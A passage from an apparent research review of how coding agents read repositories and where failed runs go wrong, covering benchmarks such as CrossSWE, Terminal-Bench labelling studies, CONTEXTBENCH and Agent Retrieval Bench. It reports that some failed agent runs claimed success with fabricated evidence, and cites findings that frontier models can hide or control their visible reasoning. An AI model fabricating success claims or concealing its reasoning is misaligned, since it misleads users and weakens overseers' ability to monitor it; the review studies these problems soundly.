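| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.0% | 182.1 | 13.31 million | $0.29 |
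| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 141.7 | 9.74 million | $0.34 |

*CrossSWE* describes two styles of work, which its team identified by reading transcripts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to find the relevant code and start editing it earlier, often in large pieces. DeepSeek and GLM spent longer exploring the repositories and their dependencies, then alternated between small edits and tests. The final patches varied much less in size than the runs did in length. The paper doesn't report the step at which the first edit occurred, so the difference in when the models started editing is based on the team's reading of the transcripts.

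The token counts suggest that fewer steps did mean less reading here, even though a single step can contain several shell commands. DeepSeek's average request held about 115,000 tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol's about 29,000. If transcripts grow steadily, the final one is about twice the average length, or roughly 230,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 60,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek therefore read or wrote about four times as much text per task, and it cost less only because its tokens are cheap.

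The best model edited early, but so did Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ranked below the slower DeepSeek, so these results don't fit a rule that agents should read for longer before they edit. They don't contradict Mehtiyev and Assunção outright either, because an agent that edits "early" in a 33-step run may still have read a lot first, unlike Claude 3 Opus, which edited before reading anything.

Chen and colleagues also split the two-repository tasks into 330 smaller ones that each needed a change in only one repository. GPT-6.1 Sol's average fell 44%, from 32.9 steps to 18.5, while DeepSeek's fell 17%, from 152.7 to 126.9. DeepSeek's long exploration thus seems to reflect its general behavior more than the extra repository, while GPT-6.1 Sol seems to adjust the length of its runs to the task. Much of the difficulty lies within a single repository, since resolve rates rose only moderately, to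 64.6% and 61.8%.

The most common failure was a mismatch between the repositories, such as one side sending data in a form that the other could not read. Among the failed runs that the team classified, this accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, 41.2% of Claude's, 40.7% of GLM's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. (The 44.2% figure appears in the paper's abstract without a note that it applies only to GPT.) DeepSeek's longer exploration may not explain its lower share, because GLM explored for almost as long and had a share close to Claude's. Incomplete implementations were the second most common failure for Claude, DeepSeek and GLM, at 25–29%.

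### Reading only a few lines

Agents can also limit how much each reading adds to the transcript. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, published a run that shows this command by command. The agent's job was to classify material from a repository, for example to decide whether a comment on a proposed change discussed a security flaw. It had a shell, a copy of the repository and a data file about the proposed change. Instead of printing the whole file, it used commands of this form:

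```
cat pull_request.json | grep '"title"' | head -1
```

Each vertical bar passes the output of one program to the next. `cat` reads the whole file, `grep` keeps the lines that contain "title", and `head -1` keeps only the first of those. The harness returns only that line, so the rest of the file never enters the transcript. The agent continued this way, reading a few lines at a time from source files until it had enough to answer.

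Härtel compared agents with models that received a fixed selection of material in a single prompt, on four classification tasks. The agents' costs hardly depended on how much material was available. Some of the single prompts overflowed the context window, but no agent run did. The agents were about as accurate as the single-prompt models and cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much on average. The comparison used older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 3) and involved no editing. Narrow reading is riskier for a bug fix than for classification, because a line that `grep` filters out may explain the fault.

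### Everyday use

In a benchmark, the agent gets one written issue and can't ask questions about it. Developers talk with their agents, and often don't want a patch. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Help with understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts.

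The order of work nevertheless resembles a benchmark run. After a request, agents mostly began by reading and searching, and edits and build commands became more common later. Of all two million tool calls, 14.7% used dedicated reading tools, 14.0% were edits and 7.7% were text searches. Another 12.3% were shell commands for handling files, including `ls`, `cat` and `find`, so the true share of reading is higher than 14.7%. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent.

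These developers are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's own repository. Sessions whose output the developer threw away are often missing from the collection. *AgentLogs*, by Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), avoids this gap because it includes failed sessions. It contains 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent, nearly all run by Copilot. The sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls, of which about 40% were file operations (viewing, editing and searching) and 37% were shell commands.

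Most work in a code editor is shorter than this. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median session had three user messages and 15 model calls and lasted about four minutes, but one session in ten had more than 100 calls. The paper describes a typical call as having 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output, not counting reasoning. This fits a harness that resends the whole transcript at every step. The data didn't include prompts, file contents or search terms, so it can't show what the agents were looking for.

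Heavy users have longer sessions. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own work with Claude Code and Codex, and the sessions averaged about 80 model calls each.

Longer runs are also linked to failure in everyday work. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) followed 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) that Copilot had opened after developers assigned it an issue. Copilot's first run tended to be shorter when the developers accepted the change, though the difficulty of the issue could explain this too. When a developer replied with a comment, the next run was about 21 rounds shorter than the first. Sohail and colleagues read 20 cases closely and found that many of these comments were small, specific requests, which would leave Copilot less to investigate.

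### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript shows which text the harness returned to the model, but not which parts of it affected the patch. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though the fixes were small and the best agent had found the right file in all 12. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether a model overlooked the important lines, misunderstood them, or understood them and chose a bad fix.

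A model's written reasoning can help show whether a result influenced its next thought, and Bouzenia and Pradel relied on it to judge this. But written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

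Contamination adds to the uncertainty, because a model that opens `structures.py` in Requests and then handles `CaseInsensitiveDict` correctly may have remembered how the class works from training rather than learned it from the file.

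## Where failed runs first go wrong: hand-labelled transcripts

Counts of searches and edits show how failed runs differ from successful ones on average, but not where a particular run went wrong. To find out, researchers read whole transcripts and mark the decisive error, the step that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. This may not be the agent's first mistake, because agents later correct some of their mistakes.

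### Three points in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled runs from Terminal-Bench. They combined seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, with three harnesses. To compare all 21 combinations on the same work, they narrowed the benchmark's 240 tasks to 89. This left 1,794 complete runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Of these runs, 1,184 failed.

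Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and listed its evidence. Two people then checked every failed run independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But both people started from the same draft, so they might have agreed less if they had labelled the runs from scratch.

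The annotators labelled up to three points in each failed run: the decisive error, lock-in (the point after which they saw no successful correction), and the first visible sign of the error, such as an error message. Some runs never produce a visible sign. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and had locked in by about step 12. Where there was a visible sign, it first appeared at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

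These figures seem to leave an agent five steps to correct itself, yet the median recovery window, from decisive error to lock-in, was one step. Both numbers can be right, as three made-up runs show:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 2 | step 12 | 10 steps |
| B | step 7 | step 8 | 1 step |
| C | step 20 | step 20 | 0 steps |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 step |

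The middle value in each column can come from a different run, so the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. In the real data, about 39% of the failed runs had no window, 44% had a window of three steps or more, and 239 runs (a fifth) had a window of more than ten. The paper's statement that visible signs appear around ten steps after the decisive error also compares two medians, so the same caution applies.

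Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" after lock-in, but specify that this means only that they observed no recovery. If an agent keeps a wrong belief until it submits, the annotators will place lock-in soon after the error, even if one more test would have made the agent change course.

### What the agents got wrong

Zhao and colleagues also labelled what triggered each decisive error.

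| Category | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
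| | Choosing a reasonable plan but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misuse of available information was the largest category for all 21 combinations, accounting for between 44% and 80% of failures. But it can be hard to distinguish from missing knowledge. For example, an agent may misread an error message because it doesn't know the tool.

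One false premise came from a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent first tried `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that `sudo` is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command, `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, produced the same message. A shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds, so the second message was evidence that `mkdir` had just created the folder. The agent then built a different folder inside its home directory, `/root`. That is the administrator's home directory, so the agent probably had full rights all along.

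Another run shows how long an error can stay hidden. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository. At step 2 it tried to find the repository and move into it:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The command printed nothing. The agent took this as success, but it was still in the folder `/app`, outside the repository. `find` had probably found no match. `dirname` returns `.`, the current folder, when given an empty path, so `cd` stays where it is and reports no error. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent set up a git branch and started on the site. Over the next 16 steps it wrote every page in the wrong folder. The problem did not show until step 23, when `git add -A` reported "not a git repository". Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would have revealed it.

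Git normally prints the same error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, but the log shows no output at step 6. If the harness lost that message, the failure was partly caused by the harness. The label "unrecoverable" looks too strong, because at step 23 the agent could perhaps still have found the repository and moved the finished pages into it.

### Errors in repository work

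Many Terminal-Bench tasks, like the one about the shared folder, require little or no searching through unfamiliar code, so the percentages above can't be applied directly to bug fixing. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) labelled a smaller set of runs that is closer to that work. It contains 102 failed runs, averaging about 52 steps, by SWE-agent, OpenHands and two other agents on tasks from 35 repositories.

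In 42 of the 102 runs, the decisive error came while the agent was still locating the relevant code. In 43 it came while the agent was writing the patch, and in 11 while it was checking the patch. In the other six, the agent misused a tool or command. The annotators counted a wrong guess as an error only once the agent had settled on it, not while it was still weighing several possibilities.

Wang and colleagues discarded all runs that failed more than one test, because these might contain several independent errors. That step alone cut the collection from 364 runs to 102. The remaining runs may have come closer to success than most failures do, so the split between searching and patching could differ in a broader sample.

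### Errors that agents correct

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

The gap between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates the difference in the agents' behaviour. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the median lock-in came about four steps before the median first visible sign. In many failed runs, the agent may have seen no sign before lock-in, as in the website example, where the message arrived 17 steps after it.

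Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 24% the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In another 28% it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 15% it kept repeating the same approach. This fits Bouzenia and Pradel's earlier finding that agents repeat themselves more in failed runs.

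In the remaining 15%, the agent mainly claimed success with fabricated evidence. Overall, 26% of failed runs contained some fabrication, whether or not it was the main activity, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in. A user who reads only the agent's closing message could therefore mistake many failed runs for successes.

Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair, but the comparison is partly circular. A successful recovery ends when the agent fixes the problem, while a failed one can go on until the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

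### Searches that narrow too early

An agent can also go wrong by searching too small an area. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. The agent receives a bug report, any attached logs and the code as it was before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but does not write a patch. The benchmark compares its answer with the blocks that three annotators marked after studying the developers' fix. The median marked block is only four lines long.

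The team ran 17 combinations of model and harness, three times on each bug. The table gives recall for whole files and for the marked blocks, for six models that all ran in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | File recall | Block recall | Block precision | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 22.0 |
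| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 31.9 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 29.9 |

The top three models are too close to rank on 120 bugs. All six found the right file more often than the right block, and the two newest needed the fewest calls. Their results still depended heavily on the wording of the bug report. When there was no usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running at the time of the crash), GPT-6 Astra's block recall was 94.8% if the report named a faulty function and 65.6% if it named no relevant function, class or file.

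Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to "tunnel vision", in which agents settle early on a plausible local explanation and seldom reopen the search. Their main example is a bug in ZooKeeper, which keeps data consistent across several servers. After a series of restarts, one server held data that the others lacked. The bug report discusses leader elections and the quorum, the majority of servers that must agree, so agents tended to search the folder `server/quorum`, where they built coherent but wrong explanations. The main cause was in the parent folder, in a `shutdown` function that kept old data in memory when a server restarted.

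Two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex on this bug began with similar searches. In one, the agent kept reading the code that synchronizes the servers and never reached the `shutdown` function. In the other, it also searched for `clear` and `shutdown` and found the function. The agents' first guess about where to look was partly right, though, because an excerpt from the answer key lists a second faulty block, inside the quorum folder.

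To measure how often agents change direction, the team took 124 runs and compared the files in the final diagnosis with the first two source files the agent opened. The diagnosis consisted entirely of other files in only 26 runs (21%), including nine of the 80 successful runs.

This is weak evidence of stubbornness. If the first two files include the right one, the agent has no reason to look elsewhere, so a better measure would cover only the runs that started in the wrong place. Based on the published counts, nine of the 26 runs that ended in new files succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). Bugs whose location is obvious from the start are probably easier, so this gap doesn't show that changing direction is harmful. Of the 124 runs, 103 used the OpenCode harness, which the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the figures provide little evidence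 about the newest models.

A small pilot tested how a wrong diagnosis affects the repair that follows. For six bugs, the team gave a repairing agent a good diagnosis, a bad one or none, with 18 attempts per condition. The agent edited the marked code in nine attempts with the good diagnosis, two with no diagnosis and zero with the bad one. The difference between two and zero could easily be chance. Experiments that plant a wrong belief in the transcript test the effect more directly.

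### Wrong answers given with high confidence

An agent's stated confidence may not show that it stopped searching too soon. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a bug fix and searches the repository's history for the commit (a recorded change) that introduced the bug. The agent runs on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and has up to 15 rounds to answer.

Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of the agent's wrong results. In 24, it chose a plausible nearby commit without tracing the bug back to its origin, and in 11 it stopped at a later, related commit. In five, it failed to follow the bug into another file. In another eight, it searched for much longer than usual and returned no answer.

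The agent had marked 40 of the 50 results as high confidence. If the eight empty results had no confidence rating, it was highly confident in 40 of the 42 wrong answers it gave. The analysis doesn't cover correct answers, so the agent may report high confidence almost every time. Either way, a user would have had little chance of spotting these errors from its confidence ratings.

### Why early errors are hard to locate

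Zhao and colleagues tested whether a second model could detect a failure during a run. They cut off 600 runs at various points, gave the partial transcripts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked whether each run had already locked in. The model's warnings were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures, catching 18.2% when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

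Locating the error after the run has ended is also hard. Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic tool, also called TrajAudit, in which a model starts from the test failure and a shortened transcript, then opens hidden steps as needed. In 52.0% of the 102 runs, the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the exact step the annotators had marked, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

The tool found errors in the first fifth of a run only 19–26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 54–57% for errors near the middle. Of its wrong predictions, 81% were too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Wang and colleagues explain that an error in the middle of a run creates a contrast between the sound steps before it and the flawed steps after it. When an agent misunderstands the problem at the start, this contrast is missing, and the tool tends to pick the later step where the misunderstanding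 first shows up in code. Human readers may do the same, in which case some decisive errors happened even earlier than their labels suggest.

### Testing the labels by restarting runs

Labelling a step as the point where a run first went wrong implies that the run would have gone differently without that mistake. Researchers can test this by correcting the step and letting the agent continue from there. Wang and colleagues did this for 30 of their runs, keeping everything before the marked step unchanged, and all 30 then succeeded.

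This shows that a correction at the marked step was enough, but not that the step caused the failure. The agent might have succeeded on a second try without any help, and the team reports no restarts without a correction for comparison. The definition is also a problem. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest step at which some alternative would have led to success. Taken literally, that could be step 1 of almost any solvable task, because a good enough first step could include the correct diagnosis. In practice, annotators choose the step by judging when the agent settled on a wrong direction.

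Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoid this problem by measuring an agent's chance of success after each step:

V(t) = p(the run succeeds | the transcript and files after step t)

One way to measure a step's effect is to restore the files and the transcript as they were after step t, let the same agent continue many times, and record the fraction of continuations, V(t), that succeed within the remaining steps. Step t lowers the success rate by V(t − 1) − V(t). In one run on Matplotlib, nine of 32 restarts succeeded from just before step 6 and none of 32 from just after it, a drop of 0.28. At that step, the agent ran a `find` command that turned its attention to the wrong class.

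The team applied this to 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, with about 330 restarts per run. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the first edit. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the decisive error came about a quarter of the way through, based on the medians (step 7 of 27). The two studies used different methods, models and tasks, so their agreement makes the early timing more credible.

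The restarts give less support to the idea of a single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, with no one step accounting for half of the loss. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. The team tested 95 of the steps they marked, and the chance of success did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did somewhat better, but there was still no drop at five of the ten labelled steps tested. The restart method often can't identify the exact step either. In simulations based on the measured curves, it did so only 28% of the time.

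The labelling instructions may partly explain the mismatch. The models and the human annotator followed rules from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which required them to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, not in hindsight. Under these rules, an error must be a decision that the agent commits to, not merely a read. Yet 81% of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues measured were reads, and only 6% were edits. The rules also allow for mistakes that don't make a run fail. The two GPT-6 models were therefore not necessarily wrong to mark mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, although Shen and colleagues count these marks as false alarms.

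*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the decisive step from the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Two careful readers using different definitions can therefore mark different steps in the same transcript and both be right.

Shen and colleagues studied only two Qwen models in one harness, and only on tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Agents restarted later in a run also had fewer steps left, which can make a late step look more harmful than it was. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was especially prone to running out of steps, but its results were otherwise similar, with a median position of 27% and a gradual decline in 40 of 60 runs.

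About three quarters of all steps in the Qwen3.6-27B runs were reads, so their 81% share of the decisive steps doesn't show that reading is especially dangerous. Because reading a file normally leaves the repository unchanged, when the chance of success falls after a read, the cause is most likely in the transcript, either in the text the command returned or in what the model wrote alongside it.

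## How much of the relevant code agents find: benchmarks with an answer key

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, and readers have to judge in hindsight where each run went wrong. With an answer key, such as a gold context, a program can score hundreds of runs at once, but any mistake in the key distorts the scores.

### Marking the gold context

*CONTEXTBENCH*, released in February 2026, has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Its team drew them from 4,497 tasks in four older benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. After removing duplicates, the team favoured tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes touch many files or distant parts of the repository. This selection partly explains low scores on the benchmark.

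Six of the authors and a group of experienced developers spent four months marking code. For each task, an annotator started from the developers' fix and traced what the changed lines depend on, such as the functions they call and the classes they inherit from. Annotators aimed to mark enough code to resolve the issue and as little else as possible. A task took about 40 minutes on average, and the totals average about 460 marked lines in four files per task.

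The team checked that the marked code was sufficient by giving GPT-5 only that code and asking for five patches. If at least one patch passed the tests, another annotator trimmed the selection and the two annotators agreed on a final version. If none passed, up to two more annotators marked the code again from scratch, and all three then reconciled their versions. The final selection for some tasks may therefore rest on the annotators' agreement rather than on a passing patch.

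GPT-5 may also have remembered the fix from its training data, which makes a passing patch weaker evidence. A comparison run without the marked code would help to rule this out, but the paper doesn't describe one. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does include such a comparison. Its benchmark has 111 commits that each introduced a security flaw, with the code needed to recognize the flaw marked by hand. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27% of attempts when it saw only the commit and in 75% when it also saw the marked code.

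### Five harnesses with the same model

The main experiments in *CONTEXTBENCH* use a subset of 500 tasks. Before submitting, the agent must list the files and line ranges it used to write its patch, and the recall and precision scores come from this list. The table shows results for GPT-5 in five harnesses. The cells for files, blocks and lines give recall / precision / F1, where a block is a definition such as a function or class.

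| Harness | Resolve rate (%) | Files (%) | Blocks (%) | Lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 47.2 | 68.2 / 70.9 / 63.4 | 64.5 / 36.9 / 37.5 | 60.6 / 30.1 / 31.2 |
| Agentless | 45.2 | 60.9 / 35.2 / 39.0 | 32.8 / 34.4 / 24.2 | 46.1 / 31.8 / 37.6 |
| SWE-agent | 49.0 | 72.6 / 53.7 / 54.4 | 62.5 / 31.2 / 28.5 | 47.6 / 22.8 / 20.8 |
| OpenHands | 49.0 | 73.3 / 40.0 / 46.3 | 50.5 / 28.3 / 19.0 | 47.2 / 20.3 / 13.0 |
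| Prometheus | 51.2 | 71.7 / 33.6 / 40.3 | 64.6 / 25.8 / 28.5 | 58.4 / 19.5 / 23.1 |

*CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that elaborate harnesses do little for retrieval and may be over-engineered, because mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, has the best F1 for files and blocks. Two of the paper's authors also worked on Prometheus, so they had no obvious reason to favour this conclusion.

The resolve rates don't support it, though. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the code, resolved 51.2% of the tasks (about 256), and mini-SWE-agent resolved 47.2% (about 236). The difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about three percentage points if the two results are treated as independent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an elaborate harness helps an agent fix bugs.

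It does suggest that F1 is a poor predictor of which harness will fix the most bugs, and that file recall is a better one. The three harnesses that listed more than 70% of the gold files resolved 49–51% of the tasks, and the other two resolved fewer. This would be expected if missing code does more harm than extra code, but five harnesses are too few to establish that.

One number in the table looks wrong. *CONTEXTBENCH* averages its scores over tasks, so each F1 should be the average of the separate F1 scores for each task. An average of this kind can never exceed the F1 calculated from the average recall and average precision, and it is usually well below it. For mini-SWE-agent's lines, the averages would give 40%, and the reported F1 is 31.2%. For Agentless they give

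2 × 0.461 × 0.318 / (0.461 + 0.318) = 0.376,

which is exactly the reported value. The team probably calculated this one figure from the averages. If so, Agentless's apparent lead on lines is an artefact, and on the same basis mini-SWE-agent would be ahead by 40% to 38%.

EuniAI's *Leaderboard*, part of the project's documentation, reports that SWE-agent found fewer of the gold files than Agentless (58% against 66%) in tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the paper, SWE-agent found more (73% against 61%). The two sets of tasks differ, which may explain the reversal. But the page also lists the same file, block and line F1 scores for GPT-5 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks like a copying error.

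### How missing code led to failed patches

The paper's appendix describes three failures in detail. In one, Prometheus's run on the Requests bug, it is doubtful that the unread constructor caused the failure. The cause is clearer in the other two.

In one of them, Agentless worked on a Django issue about error E028, which Django reports when two models use the same database table. Agentless picked ten files, half of them from the folder that defines models, but not `model_checks.py`, which produces the error. Its later steps could choose only among those files, so it changed how Django names tables instead of changing the check. A text search for "E028" would probably have led to the right file.

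OpenHands had a different problem with a Django bug that affected time zones in several databases. It searched for a function that exists only in MySQL, so it found only Django's MySQL code. A folder listing showed the equivalent SQLite and Oracle folders, but the agent didn't open the relevant files in them. It couldn't run MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite, but then it fixed only the MySQL code.

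### Four models in the same harness

All four models in this comparison date from 2025 and ran in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Resolve rate (%) | Files (%) | Blocks (%) | Lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 72.0 / 66.5 / 62.4 | 63.1 / 44.9 / 42.0 | 58.8 / 37.4 / 34.4 |
| GPT-5 | 47.2 | 68.2 / 70.9 / 63.4 | 64.5 / 36.9 / 37.5 | 60.6 / 30.1 / 31.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.2 | 66.0 / 69.3 / 61.5 | 47.8 / 57.6 / 42.2 | 40.4 / 48.5 / 33.2 |
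| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4 | 58.7 / 75.2 / 60.0 | 39.3 / 63.2 / 40.3 | 31.3 / 52.9 / 31.1 |

File recall again ranks the four models in the same order as their resolve rates. The paper also claims that all the models favour recall over precision, but in the table Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have higher precision than recall at every level. The claim holds for Claude, but for GPT-5 it holds only below the file level.

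Most of the models have much lower recall for lines than for files. *A^2Agent* (2026), a paper on training models to locate code, found a similar gap between files and functions on 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall was 64% for files and 38% for functions, and GPT-5's was 62% and 33%.

The models also read in very different ways. A retrieval step below is a step in which the agent looks at code.

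| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Cost per task | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119.3 | $0.45 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 29.7 | $0.76 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26.3 | $0.38 | 0.431 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12.0 | $0.91 | 0.435 |

GPT-5 read code in a few large chunks, while Devstral 2 read many small ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 700 lines per task for GPT-5 and 265 for Devstral 2, including lines they read more than once. Devstral 2 therefore read less than half as much code but cost twice as much. Many short steps are expensive because the harness resends the transcript at each step, though the two companies' prices also differ.

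Devstral 2 retrieved small amounts of code at a time, but on average 67% of what it retrieved in a step was code it had already seen, compared with 49% for GPT-5 and 71% for Claude. The paper credits Claude's high resolve rate to its balance between the number and size of its steps. But the reason may instead be that Claude writes better patches, and a comparison of four models can't separate the two explanations.

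### Code seen and code used

The usage drop measures how much of the gold context an agent saw but left out of its final list:

usage drop = 1 − (gold code in the final list) / (gold code seen during the run)

If an agent sees 40 gold lines and lists 30 of them, the drop is 0.25. The drop ranges from 0.18 for GPT-5 to 0.44 for Devstral 2. *CONTEXTBENCH* interprets it as a failure to use the code, and suggests that this failure explains the low resolve rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2.

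However, the code an agent lists may differ from the code that influenced its patch. An agent might read a helper function, learn that it already works, and leave it off the list even though this knowledge shaped the fix. The prompt asks for "ONLY the specific code sections" that the agent examined to create the patch, and a model could take this to mean just the lines it changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have the largest drops and also the highest precision for blocks and lines, as one would expect if they simply wrote shorter lists.

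The record of what an agent saw also depends partly on the agent. In OpenHands, the model must write down the file and line range before each command that prints code.

Newer models show a larger gap between viewing relevant code and using it in security work. Li and colleagues ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and asked them to decide whether a commit introduced a flaw and to cite their evidence. The models viewed 73–92% of the marked code, measured by block, but cited only 9–36%. GPT-5.5 viewed 73% and cited 36%, Claude Opus 4.8 viewed 81% and cited 34%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86% and cited 13%. This gap is not directly comparable to the usage drop in *CONTEXTBENCH*, because a list of evidence for a human reviewer is naturally selective.

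Models that cited more code did not reliably give better verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 14% of the marked code and gave the correct verdict 75% of the time, while Kimi K3 cited 36% and was correct 56% of the time. These verdict scores are a weak measure, because every commit in the benchmark introduced a flaw, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Still, a short list of cited code is poor evidence that a model ignored the rest of what it read. Experiments such as SWE-Explore, which restrict the code an agent can see, are a better way to learn which code matters.

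### Agent Retrieval Bench: clues other than issues

Programmers also have to find code when they write tests, answer review comments or trace an error. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, which Qin and Xie released in July 2026, has 427 samples from such situations in 25 repositories. It scores only whether the agent finds the right files, and the agent doesn't write a patch.

| Task | Samples | Clue | Files to find |
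|---|---|---|---|
| code2test | 106 | A description of a code change | Existing tests related to the change |
| comment2context | 80 | A review comment and the file it concerns | Other files needed to deal with the comment |
| trace2code | 101 | The output of a failed test | The source files that caused the failure |
| edit2ripple | 58 | One edit and its purpose | Other files that the edit affects |
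| No right answer | 82 | An issue | None |

In one trace2code sample from Gin, a web framework, the output reports an undefined name in `debug_test.go`, but the answer is `debug.go`, where the developers later made the fix. The samples with no right answer include 50 real issues whose cause lay outside the repository. For example, a user of the testing tool pytest reported a crash that came from a bug in Python itself. The other 32 were made by pairing an issue with the wrong repository.

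Qin and Xie analysed logged runs by three agents on the 287 samples from the first three tasks. GPT-5.4-mini never touched a gold file in 35% of the samples, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for GPT-5.5, both running in Codex. When the agents did reach a gold file, it was typically the second or third time they looked at a file. They looked at few files, averaging about three per sample for GPT-5.4-mini and six file events per sample for the models in Codex.

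The type of clue made a large difference in another experiment, where Codex could only list folders, search text, read files and submit an answer. It read a gold file in 91% of the trace2code samples, 42% of the code2test samples and 26% of the comment2context samples. Test output often names the code involved, while a review comment may give almost no hint of where else to look.

Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key. Qin and Xie derived their answers from the files developers changed and checked them with automated rules and a model, but they acknowledge that other useful files may be unmarked. In one published sample, from the Rust library Tokio, the reviewer's comment is "Please also test the `drop(tx)` case", and the answer is `chan.rs`, which the developers changed after the comment. An agent might be able to write that test without opening `chan.rs`. The sample's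 record also lists `chan.rs` as a distractor, meaning a file that looks relevant but is not the answer. The main scoring doesn't use the distractor list, but the contradiction shows that errors got through the checks.

An agent that finds the right file still has to find the relevant lines in it. The median gold file has 515 lines, and in the three tasks with marked lines, the median marked passage takes up less than 5% of its file.

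### Starting the search from different files

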